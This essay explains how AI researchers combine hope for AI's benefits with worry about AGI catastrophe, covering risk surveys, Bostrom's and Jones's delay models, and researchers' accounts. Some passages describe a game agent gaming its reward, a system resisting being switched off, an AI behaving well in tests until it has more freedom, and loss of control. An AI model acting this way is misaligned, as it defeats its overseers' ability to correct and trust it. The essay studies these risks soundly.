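# Hope for AI's benefits and worry about artificial general intelligence in the same people

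## What the hope and the worry each claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a capable human. Many of the researchers who build or study AI expect such systems to speed up science, cure diseases and make the world much richer. Many also see a real chance, often 5% or 10%, that advanced AI will kill everyone or that humanity will lose control of its future. Often these are the same people, and some work at companies trying to build AGI.

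The philosopher Joe Carlsmith holds both the hope and the worry. In late 2025 he left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation where he had spent almost seven years studying risks from AI, for Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a double-digit probability that the technology his new employer and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He called the medical and economic benefits serious but said they do not currently justify the risk of anyone building superintelligence, and he supports enforced limits on everyone until people understand far better how to build it safely. Even so, he thought Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading AI company can publish credible evidence of danger and set an example of good practice. In a footnote, he added that humanity will eventually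 need advanced AI, or something equally capable, to come anywhere near its full potential.

One reader commented that Carlsmith's post reads as "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and then concludes the opposite. Another replied that Carlsmith simply weighs the objections and the answers differently. Judging whether he contradicts himself requires defining a few terms and then separating the several claims that "optimism" and "worry" can refer to.

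### The basic terms

AGI has never had one agreed meaning. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can work almost anywhere human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, a co-author of the paper, coined the term independently in 2001. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose comparing a system with a sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, on ten faculties that range from perception to social cognition. If a system scored above the sample's median on all ten faculties, it would match at least half of those people, and if it reached the 99th percentile on all of them, it would match almost anyone in the sample. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and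 on its scale OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts, asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a much higher standard than matching the median adult, so a researcher who expects AGI soon and another who expects HLMI late may not disagree.

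Superintelligence is a system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The largest hopes and the worst fears mostly concern superintelligence, though writers switch between that term and "artificial general intelligence." In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) deliberately defines neither term precisely, because his argument does not depend on where the line between them falls. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind current AI, points out in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that a system could do great harm before reaching superintelligence. It could still be worse than people at some things if it were good enough at, say, hacking and persuasion.

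An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss would occur if humans survived but permanently lost all say over their future. "Catastrophe" is a looser term. Bengio also uses it for severe damage to human rights and democracy, so two researchers who both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% may have quite different events in mind.

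Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recalled an early alignment failure in his speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). In 2016, he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, described an AI agent that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game, with the score as its reward. The agent found a barrel worth many points in the middle of the course. Instead of finishing the race, it drove through the barrel over and over, hitting walls and catching fire along the way.

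In that case the agent did exactly what the reward specified, but the reward was wrong. Carlsmith calls this kind of failure a King Midas problem. He separates it from cases where a system does not obey its instructions, which he suspects are the larger part of the danger. Bengio described the second kind on a World Economic Forum podcast, saying that current AI systems have "goals that we did not put in".

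Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct them. The boat was misaligned, but anyone could have switched it off. Misalignment becomes loss of control only when the system is capable enough or widespread enough to keep people from correcting it.

Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool for it, and it can happen with a perfectly obedient system. Bengio keeps it apart from misalignment in a small poll that he invites experts to take. They estimate four probabilities, all on the assumption that society makes no relevant change in regulation:

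- A: within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company could afford.
- B: given A, someone deliberately instructs such an AI to do something catastrophic (misuse).
- C: given A, someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: given A and either B or C, existing defences prevent the catastrophe.

The overall risk is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)), where the square bracket is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. With invented values of 50% for A, 20% each for B and C, and 70% for D, the risk is 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.3, or about 5%. If researchers solved alignment completely, P(C) would fall to zero, but the risk would still be 3%, all of it from misuse. The assumption about regulation also matters, because someone who expects governments to act could give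 a frightening answer to Bengio's poll and a much calmer forecast for the actual future.

### Three meanings of optimism, three of worry

A researcher who calls herself optimistic about AI may mean that the benefits would be large if things go well, that things will probably go well, or that development should go ahead. The first is a value judgement, the second a forecast and the third a policy position, and she can hold any one of them without holding the others.

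Conditional optimism is the belief that advanced AI will bring great benefits if its dangers are handled. Bengio holds it in the FAQ, where he grants that more powerful AI "can be immensely useful" and says that people must reduce the risks to get the benefits. A person can hold this belief whatever they forecast, even if they expect a bad outcome. Unconditional optimism is the forecast that advanced AI will turn out well. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of researchers in which 11% were certain of this, giving no probability to a neutral or bad outcome from HLMI, and suggests that they may be overconfident.

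When someone's optimism changes, it is usually because their forecast has changed. Bengio had thought all along that the benefits were large, but he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" in a year because his latest research pointed to a technical solution to the biggest safety risks.

Clark uses "optimist" in yet another way. In his speech, technology optimists think that people can build AGI and that it might arrive soon, while technology pessimists think it is impossible. By that definition, a person who expected AGI next year and extinction the year after would be an optimist. Clark is optimistic about both the pace of progress and the prospects of alignment, but he adds that he is "deeply afraid" and that success is not certain. These positions are consistent, but a listener who hears only "optimist" will not know which he holds.

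Worry divides in much the same way. A worried researcher may think that catastrophe is possible, meaning that its probability is too high to ignore. She may also think that it is more likely than not, or that development should slow or stop. Carlsmith's "double-digit" probability is clearly too high to ignore, but he may or may not think catastrophe likely, since 12% and 70% are both double-digit. His support for limits is a separate claim, with its own reasons.

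Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make all three claims in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and call for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom notes that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. If he reads them correctly, two of the field's most pessimistic writers still accept that the benefits would be large if things went well.

### Which claims fit together

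| | Catastrophe is possible | Catastrophe is likely | Development should slow or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefits would be large if things go well** | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| **Things will probably go well** | Consistent | Conflict, if both forecasts assume the same conditions | Consistent |
| **Development should go ahead** | Consistent | Depends on what one values and on what others will do | Conflict, unless the claims concern different actors or stages |

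Much of what looks paradoxical from outside is the pairing of "will probably go well" with "catastrophe is possible", and here numbers help. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to spread 100% over five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. Imagine a researcher who answers like this:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 30% |
| Good | 30% |
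| Neutral | 20% |
| Bad | 10% |
| Extremely bad (human extinction) | 10% |

She gives good outcomes a total of 60% and bad ones 20%, so she is a net optimist who thinks a good result is three times as likely as a bad one. In the same five numbers, she also gives a one-in-ten chance that her own field will end humanity if it succeeds in building HLMI. (If she thinks HLMI has only an 80% chance of ever arriving, her overall figure for extinction by this route is 8%.) Her answers are not unusual, since almost half of the net optimists in the survey gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes.

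Her probabilities alone are not enough to decide whether to pursue HLMI. Suppose she scores the extremely good outcome at +10, the good one at +3, the neutral one at 0 and the bad one at −3. If she scores extinction at −10, the average is +2.6 and HLMI looks worth having. If she scores it at −50, because it would also wipe out every later generation, the average is −1.4. The average is zero when extinction scores −36. Two researchers could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to go ahead, only because one of them thinks extinction is far worse than the best outcome is good. Even a positive average would mean only that HLMI now is better than no HLMI at all, and waiting might be better still.

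Bostrom takes this reasoning much further and makes a case for going ahead even when catastrophe is likely. He compares humanity to a patient who will die of heart disease without a dangerous operation. Suppose that people alive today have 40 more years to live on average. Suppose also that superintelligence, if it goes well, would bring medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

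The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If success added only 20 years, for an expected total of 60, the same calculation would put the limit at one third. The calculation also counts only people who already exist. Bostrom leaves future generations to later work, and his preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* stresses that other important factors affect which timeline would be best all things considered. The mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing ahead, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

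Carlsmith's objection applies even if one accepts Bostrom's focus on living people. He thinks that even someone entirely selfish should probably want to delay superintelligence by at least a few years, because developing it would be safer by then. The 97% figure doesn't address this objection, since it comes from a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom's position is closer to Carlsmith's than that figure suggests, because when he adds the option of waiting to his model, the best choice is often to wait if the initial risk is high, typically for less than ten years.

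Bostrom and Carlsmith each reconcile the remaining pair, going ahead and stopping, which seem directly opposed. Bostrom assigns them to different stages. For many of his settings, the best course is to move quickly until AGI is technically within reach, then pause briefly before full deployment. Carlsmith assigns them to different actors. He wants everyone to stop, and he thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else may do it anyway. Since some of Anthropic's rivals seem set on continuing whatever it does, he does not think it should now shut down alone, though he can imagine a time when it should. His position is consistent, but whether it is right depends on facts about the rivals and about Anthropic's conduct, and he admits he is less sure about Anthropic's conduct than he would like.

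### What each kind of evidence can show

Bostrom's inequality can show that, under stated premises, a high estimate of risk is consistent with a wish to go ahead, but not that anyone holds both views for those reasons. First-person accounts are better evidence of why a particular person holds them, though they have the weaknesses of all testimony. Carlsmith, for example, says his salary, company shares and like-minded colleagues could bias his judgement.

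Measuring how common a view is requires a survey, and the results hold for the people who replied (15% of those Grace and colleagues contacted) and for the wording they saw. Charters, open letters and speeches like Clark's are evidence of how people choose to present hope and worry in public, which may differ from the probabilities they would write down in private. Measuring a message's effect on an audience requires an experiment, in which researchers show different versions to randomly chosen groups and compare the answers. Researchers might find that a sentence about extinction makes readers more willing to support regulation, but that result would not be evidence of how likely extinction is.

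## Arguments that tie the benefits to the danger

Arguments that advanced AI will bring great benefits and arguments that it will pose great danger usually both assume that machines will become far more capable than people. A system that could cure diseases that scientists cannot would need to understand biology better than they do, and the same understanding would help someone design a plague. The economist Charles Jones (2023) argues in *The A.I. Dilemma* that the futures in which AI raises living standards most are also the ones in which it seems most likely to threaten human existence. If he is right, a person who comes to expect more from AI should become both more hopeful and more afraid.

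### From capability to hope and fear

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the premise its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was still hopeful, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

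He gives a reason to expect the capability but none to expect docility, which he states only as a condition. The explosion is also less certain than he made it sound. If each generation of machines took twice as long to design as the one before, progress would soon become very slow. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) discusses a related objection, that science depends on observations that can take a long time, and cleverer thinking does not speed them up. He expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks and then run into new ones. Slower progress would delay both the benefits and the danger, but it would give people more time to respond.

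Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had already attacked the belief that a machine can do only what people put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed to checkers programs that learned from earlier games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He worried most about speed, because people might not realize they should stop a machine until it was too late. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A military machine trained on war games might likewise win on points at the cost of national survival, if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted.

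Wiener wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He also doubted that Good's condition could hold for long. He argued that slave owners wanted slaves who were both clever and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, turned Wiener's warning into a general argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Engineers usually build an AI system to achieve an objective they specify, but nobody can write down everything people care about. If the objective leaves out some of the things that matter, a capable system will often push those to extremes whenever doing so helps even slightly. In Russell's example, people ask a system to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter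 of the oxygen in the atmosphere. People might not be able to switch such a system off, because almost any objective gives a machine a reason to prevent being switched off before it has achieved that objective. The same mistake in the objective does more harm in a more capable system, because that system finds more extreme solutions and is harder to stop.

In this argument, an AI system could endanger people through indifference, without hating them. The Singularity Institute, the research group Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote in an early statement that people need scarce resources to survive and that an AI system might have other uses for those resources.

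Even if today's language models understand what people mean, and would know that the factory's owner did not want to drown in bottles, they might not act on that understanding. Carlsmith worries more about this kind of failure. Russell's argument about badly specified objectives covers only King Midas problems, though his point about the off switch also applies to disobedience.

Russell also uses the argument to support his hopes. He proposes machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, are uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. If a person reaches for the off switch, such a machine has evidence that it was about to do something unwanted, and so has a reason to let them use it. But it would lose that reason to defer if it became confident in a mistaken picture of what people want.

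### How long a delay is worth

Someone who accepts both the hope and the fear still has to decide how much delay a given gain in safety is worth. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) concludes that, for a utilitarian who counts all future lives equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Delay does waste a great deal of potential value, because the reachable universe could support an enormous number of good lives. But the future could also be extremely long. If it lasts a billion years and each year is worth about the same, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of the total, and cutting extinction risk by one percentage point saves the same amount on average.

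This treats waiting as safe, apart from the lost time. If something else might destroy humanity in the meantime, the best delay is far shorter. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs those background dangers against the risk of launching. Suppose other causes carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and AI would carry a 10% risk if launched today. If a year of safety research lowers the AI risk to 9.5%, waiting raises humanity's chance of surviving both from 90% to about 90.4%. If the research lowers the AI risk only to 9.95%, waiting slightly reduces that chance. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles. Spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce the total risk, since it could tempt such actors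 to launch.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones asks how long people should run an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. A journal published the final version of the paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), and the working paper of 2023 sets out the simple model with these symbols:

- T is the number of years for which people run the AI.
- g is the growth rate of consumption while it runs, which Jones sets at 10% a year.
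- δ is the yearly risk of extinction while it runs.
- c₀ is consumption per person at the start, and c is consumption at the end, so c = c₀e^(gT).
- u(c) is utility, the well-being a person gets from a year of consuming c, with death counted as zero.
- u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption.
- N is the number of people, and ρ is the rate at which they discount the future.

The chance of surviving the whole period is e^(−δT), and expected welfare is

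e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

A larger T makes the survivors richer and survival less likely. N and ρ multiply everything equally, so they do not affect the best choice. It pays to keep running the AI as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year on average, so v(c) is roughly 6 today. At a yearly risk of 1%, the expected loss in the first year of AI is 1% of 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. AI brings growth of 10% that year, so it is worth using. At a yearly risk of 2%, the expected loss is 12%, which exceeds the growth, and people should never switch the AI on.

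As people get richer, v rises, because each extra purchase matters less and staying alive matters more. With a yearly risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, so they should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, the rate at which the value of extra consumption falls. Jones uses a standard utility function, u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), which becomes ū + ln c when γ is 1. He chooses the constant ū so that v equals 6 today.

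If today's consumption counts as 1 and γ is 1, then v = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. If γ is 2, then v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by just 57%. Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1% are:

| γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
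| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

People who agree that the yearly risk is 1% could reasonably accept a total risk of one in three or refuse anything above 2%, depending only on how much they value extra wealth. Jones says that the yearly risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up", so the table is not a forecast. The model is also static, so all the growth and danger arrive at once and people cannot make the AI safer by waiting.

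When γ is above 1, utility cannot exceed ū, however rich people become. For γ = 2, utility is 6 today and its ceiling is 7, so even an AI that brought infinite wealth overnight would raise it by only a sixth. In Jones's richer model, the decision is yes or no. The highest acceptable risk is then one minus the ratio of utility without the AI to utility with it, according to notes of his 2023 lecture in the Princeton series Markus Academy. In this example that is 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. The limit would be lower if people expected to grow richer without the AI.

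Longer lives escape this ceiling because they add years, not more goods in the same years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI cuts the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5% and changes nothing else, and that people discount the future at 1% a year. The expected value of a life is utility per year divided by the sum of the discount rate and the death rate, so it rises from 50 to about 67 times yearly utility. The acceptable risk is then 1 − 50/67, or 25%, even with no gain in wealth. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024) reports a similar result from Jones's model, in which halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more. A researcher who expects AI to cure cancer can therefore rationally tolerate much more danger than one who expects it only to make people rich.

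The model also predicts that groups will disagree. An extra thousand dollars helps a poor person more than a rich one, so poor people should be more willing to gamble. Jones adds in the SIEPR article that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. If so, the people making the decision may accept a gamble that most people exposed to it would refuse.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies the same valuation of life to spending to reduce the risk from AI. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. By that standard, someone who hopes for rapid growth and puts the risk from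 AI at 1% has good reason to want heavy spending on safety.

### Timing for people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 work on timing leaves out future generations, whose interests drove his argument for patience in 2003. Most people alive today would die during a long delay, so for them waiting is expensive. How long they should wait depends on how fast safety improves. Bostrom's formula, rearranged, gives the level to which the risk of catastrophe should fall before launch:

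(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, 1/40, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400, and r is the continuous rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If the risk shrinks by 10% a year, people should launch once it falls to about 19%, which takes about nine years from a starting risk of 50%. If it shrinks by 50% a year, they should wait until it falls to about 3%, which takes four years. If it shrinks by only 1% a year, they should launch at once at a risk of 50%, because waiting would reduce the risk too slowly to be worthwhile.

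That last result will seem reckless to many readers, and it depends partly on the death rate Bostrom chose, a constant 1/40, or 2.5% of people each year. By his own count, 170,000 people die each day. That is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of a world population of some eight billion. The constant rate gives the right average lifespan, but it places many deaths in the near future that would actually come in old age. For a delay of a few years, it overstates the loss from waiting about threefold.

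The best waiting times in Bostrom's model also grow if extra years of life lose value as they accumulate, a change he makes because few people would accept a coin flip between a doubled lifespan and immediate death. Discounting the future also lengthens the best wait when life after AGI is no better than life now, but can shorten it when life after AGI is much better. He argues for pausing just before full deployment because researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and could use its abilities in their work. He assumes that safety progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year and slower afterwards. His conclusion is plausible, but this schedule is an assumption, and developers would have to stop just when deployment had become most tempting.

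Bostrom and Jones both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. The expected number of deaths is the same, but many people would reject the equivalence. A plan certain to kill 800 million people for the benefit of the rest would look like mass murder. But someone who cares about humanity's survival as such may think a 10% chance of extinction is far worse than losing a tenth of the population, because humanity can recover from that loss.

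Bostrom told a critic of the forum version that the paper's focus on living people might be one component of a more plausible view. His two papers can therefore be compatible. A person who gives weight to both living and future people will want a delay between a few years and the very long delays that *Astronomical Waste* allows.

The rate of safety progress is still a guess in all of these arguments. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a model around this uncertainty. His scenario uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, going at full speed from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk near 1% but, for fear of a rival, doesn't want to delay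 any milestone by more than a year.

Without protection, the final system would exceed the monthly limit about 57-fold, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, nobody can keep both promises. Gan's numbers are assumptions too. But two people who start from the same estimate of danger will value a year's delay very differently if one expects safety research to work quickly and the other expects it to make no progress.

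### Positions that reject the pairing

The investor Marc Andreessen accepts AI's benefits but dismisses the danger. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, because AI is code that people build and control, not a living thing that evolved to fight for survival. He also complains that people who warn of extinction offer no testable hypothesis. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he adds that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented.

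The argument about evolution does not address what Wiener and Russell claim, since the bottle factory ruins its owner without being alive or wanting to survive. AI could also be dangerous while people remain in control of it. Nielsen points out that a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do immense harm if it obeyed a doomsday cult. He thinks the basic problem is how much power such a system gives to whoever directs it.

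Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is harder to meet. Nielsen offers three reasons why a detailed case is difficult to make. If people can describe a route to catastrophe today, discovering it does not require superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning may lead people to prevent the disaster it predicts. And people who think of a workable route are reluctant to publish it. All three reasons are sensible, but they only explain why evidence might be missing, and they would apply equally well if the danger were imaginary.

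Any calculation that takes AI's benefits seriously has to count the lives lost to delay. If AI would otherwise end all deaths immediately, which is a generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to about 62 million deaths. But if that year lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points, it would save more living people, on average, than would die because of the delay. Andreessen's argument therefore holds only if the danger is close to zero or delay would do almost nothing to reduce it. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, his own concern for lives could justify waiting.

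Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that nobody can reach the benefits with present methods. Developers train modern AI systems instead of designing their inner workings, and training rewards a system's behaviour regardless of the goals behind it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the resulting goals would not be the ones developers intended, that a superintelligence would pursue them at humanity's expense, and that nobody would survive to learn from the failure. As Bostrom describes it, they propose a treaty with no end date that would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

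Even Bostrom's simplest calculation supports never launching AGI if the risk is above his 97% limit. For those who count only people alive now, the argument for never launching requires near-certainty of disaster, though a much lower risk can justify a long wait. That certainty is hard to reach when it depends on several claims. Someone who gives 80% to each of three independent claims (the goals will be wrong, the system will be able to defeat humanity, and nobody will correct it in time) gets a combined probability of only about 51%. That would still be an appalling risk, and a person who cares about future generations could support a halt at a far lower one.

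Bostrom also lists many ways a halt could backfire. Work might move to secret military programmes or less careful countries, and enforcement might need a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. If computer hardware kept improving during the halt, AI might advance explosively once it ended. Or the halt might never end, and people would lose the benefits for good. These objections matter less to someone who thinks death is almost certain without a halt than to someone who puts the risk at 10%, who might prefer a short pause late in development. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause if it has time to spare, since this needs no global enforcement and ends once a competitor catches up. But he notes that the leaders are currently only a few months apart.

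Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt the premise that the other positions share. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because firms and institutions had to reorganise before they could make much use of them. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world, and expect people to keep control of that power. If they are right, Good's intelligence explosion will not carry over into the economy, and neither sudden abundance nor sudden catastrophe will follow.

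They also reply to the bottle factory story that a business would try an AI system on smaller jobs before giving it control of anything important, and that a system that took instructions absurdly literally would fail at those jobs. This is persuasive about King Midas problems, but less so about a system that understands what its testers want and behaves well until it has more freedom, because its success on small tests would be weak evidence of how it would handle larger jobs. The reply also assumes that businesses will be patient even when a competitor is not.

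In Jones's model, running AI is worthwhile at the start only if growth is at least six times the yearly risk of extinction, so with growth of 3% instead of 10%, people should refuse any yearly risk above 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the "normal technology" view, can accept slower growth and still want AI to go ahead, because they think catastrophic misalignment is speculative and ordinary safeguards can deal with most other harms. They would have to reconsider if AI began to speed up research dramatically, since both the large benefits and the large risks depend on that speedup.

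### Nielsen's wise optimism

Nielsen had written a book on neural networks, and came to worry about AI enough to consider taking the book offline. He asks whether someone who believes in the danger can still be an optimist about science. He also worries about what he calls "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that a small group could follow cheaply to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks people will probably discover some under existing institutions, and that superintelligence would speed this up.

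Ignorance of a danger is poor protection against it, and even experts can miss or underestimate what is physically possible. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, called the atomic bomb project a foolish thing and declared, as an expert in explosives, that the bomb would never go off. The people who build a dangerous technology can also misjudge it. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes a 1954 thermonuclear test that yielded 15 megatons when its designers had expected 6. These cases do not establish that a cheap recipe for ruin exists, and Nielsen admits that he asks readers to accept that premise without a detailed argument.

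Nielsen also takes the opposing evidence seriously. Over the past four centuries technology has given individuals much more power, but violence between people has fallen and life has become safer. One common explanation is that norms, institutions and cooperation improved faster than the means of destruction. Nielsen thinks this was a great achievement that people have to keep working to maintain, and he criticises those who treat it as automatic. He writes that an optimist who denies the risk is like a cancer patient who "chooses optimism" and ignores the diagnosis. The comparison is fair only if the risk is real, which Andreessen disputes.

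Nielsen's alternative is "coceleration", which means speeding up safety along with capability. He defines safety broadly. A company can make its own model obedient, but much of what keeps people safe lies outside any one product. For example, immunity in a population can make an otherwise deadly pathogen harmless. Markets will not supply some kinds of protection and may work against others, so an optimist should ask which kinds of safety society undersupplies and build institutions to provide them.

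This optimism is conditional, and it comes with a programme of work that depends on defences being possible. Nielsen accepts that some recipes for ruin may be almost impossible to defend against, whatever other technology people develop first. The only protection against those may be to leave the relevant branch of science unexplored.

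## Researchers' own accounts of becoming worried

Wiener and Good had published the main arguments for worry by 1965, but for decades most AI researchers weren't very worried. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell have described how they came to worry. All four worked to advance AI before they warned about it, and none has entirely given up hope for it.

### Yoshua Bengio

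When Bengio began his research in 1986, he wanted to find the principles behind intelligence, which he suspected were few and simple, like the laws of physics. He explains in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an August 2023 essay, that he gave little thought to harmful uses because his results seemed so far from human abilities. After companies took up deep learning in the 2010s, he thought more about its effects on society, mostly the good ones. He worked on drug discovery, climate change and ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems.

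In 2019 he read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible*. He followed the argument about misaligned machines but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. He still thought AI research was on a good course and needed only adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons.

He lists the reasons that persuaded him not to worry at the time. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He expected society to enjoy many benefits before any danger arrived. It also seemed pointless to design safety measures for future systems that would probably work differently from current ones. All of these reasons depended on human-level AI being far away, so they became much weaker once he expected it sooner.

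After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found incoherent answers, which suggested that it still lacked deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two he was impressed by how well it handled language. Its successor, GPT-4, reasoned better, though he thought its designers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. He had also spent more than two years on his own method for giving neural networks deliberate reasoning. If scale alone had achieved so much, the remaining gap might close soon.

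Bengio now puts human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence. In his FAQ on catastrophic risks, he gives the same range with 95% confidence and says his earlier estimate was 20 to 100 years. The figures are rough, but he now expects human-level AI much sooner than he did before.

His concern grew over the winter and spring of 2023, and much of it was about misuse. Language models had learned a great deal about people, which criminals or hostile governments could exploit. Anyone could retrain a harmless model for malicious purposes with little data and at almost no cost, and a program called AutoGPT had shown how easily a chatbot could become an agent that pursues goals on the internet. He signed an open letter calling for a pause. He also read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He had read about the danger of losing control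 in Russell's book four years earlier, but it did not seem urgent to him until ChatGPT.

ChatGPT was good evidence that AI was advancing faster than Bengio had expected, but much weaker evidence that a more capable system would escape control. For the second claim, he relied on argument and on the lack of any proven way to prevent a loss of control.

Bengio's explanation for looking away describes what psychologists call motivated reasoning, in which people favour conclusions that suit them. Most researchers want to believe that they are good people doing useful work. If AI might destroy humanity, they have to question the value of that work, so they are tempted to dismiss the idea or settle for reassuring arguments. Bengio told Time that it was like learning, after a life of trying to act well, that "you've been actually building a bomb that's going to kill everyone".

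Strong feelings also pushed Bengio toward worry. He writes about his grandson, then 20 months old, who would be only 21 at the latest date in Bengio's range for human-level AI. But on some days he wished he could brush these thoughts away, and he opens the FAQ by saying he would really like to be convinced that people need not worry.

Motivated reasoning could plausibly explain why researchers paid the danger little attention for years, but it does not show whether the danger is real. A researcher might dismiss the danger to protect her self-image and still be right. Someone who has publicly warned of catastrophe also has a reputation to protect, which is a motive to keep warning. Bengio accepts this and says his own biases may mislead him. He criticises both those who are certain of doom and those who ridicule the fear as science fiction.

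Bengio also thinks some of the disagreement comes from two ideas of caution. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction about a 10% chance of being possible. He thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while his colleague Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio thinks scientists should, like Fermi, avoid claims they cannot support, but decision-makers should prepare for dangers they cannot rule out. Two researchers who both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% could therefore sound very different in public.

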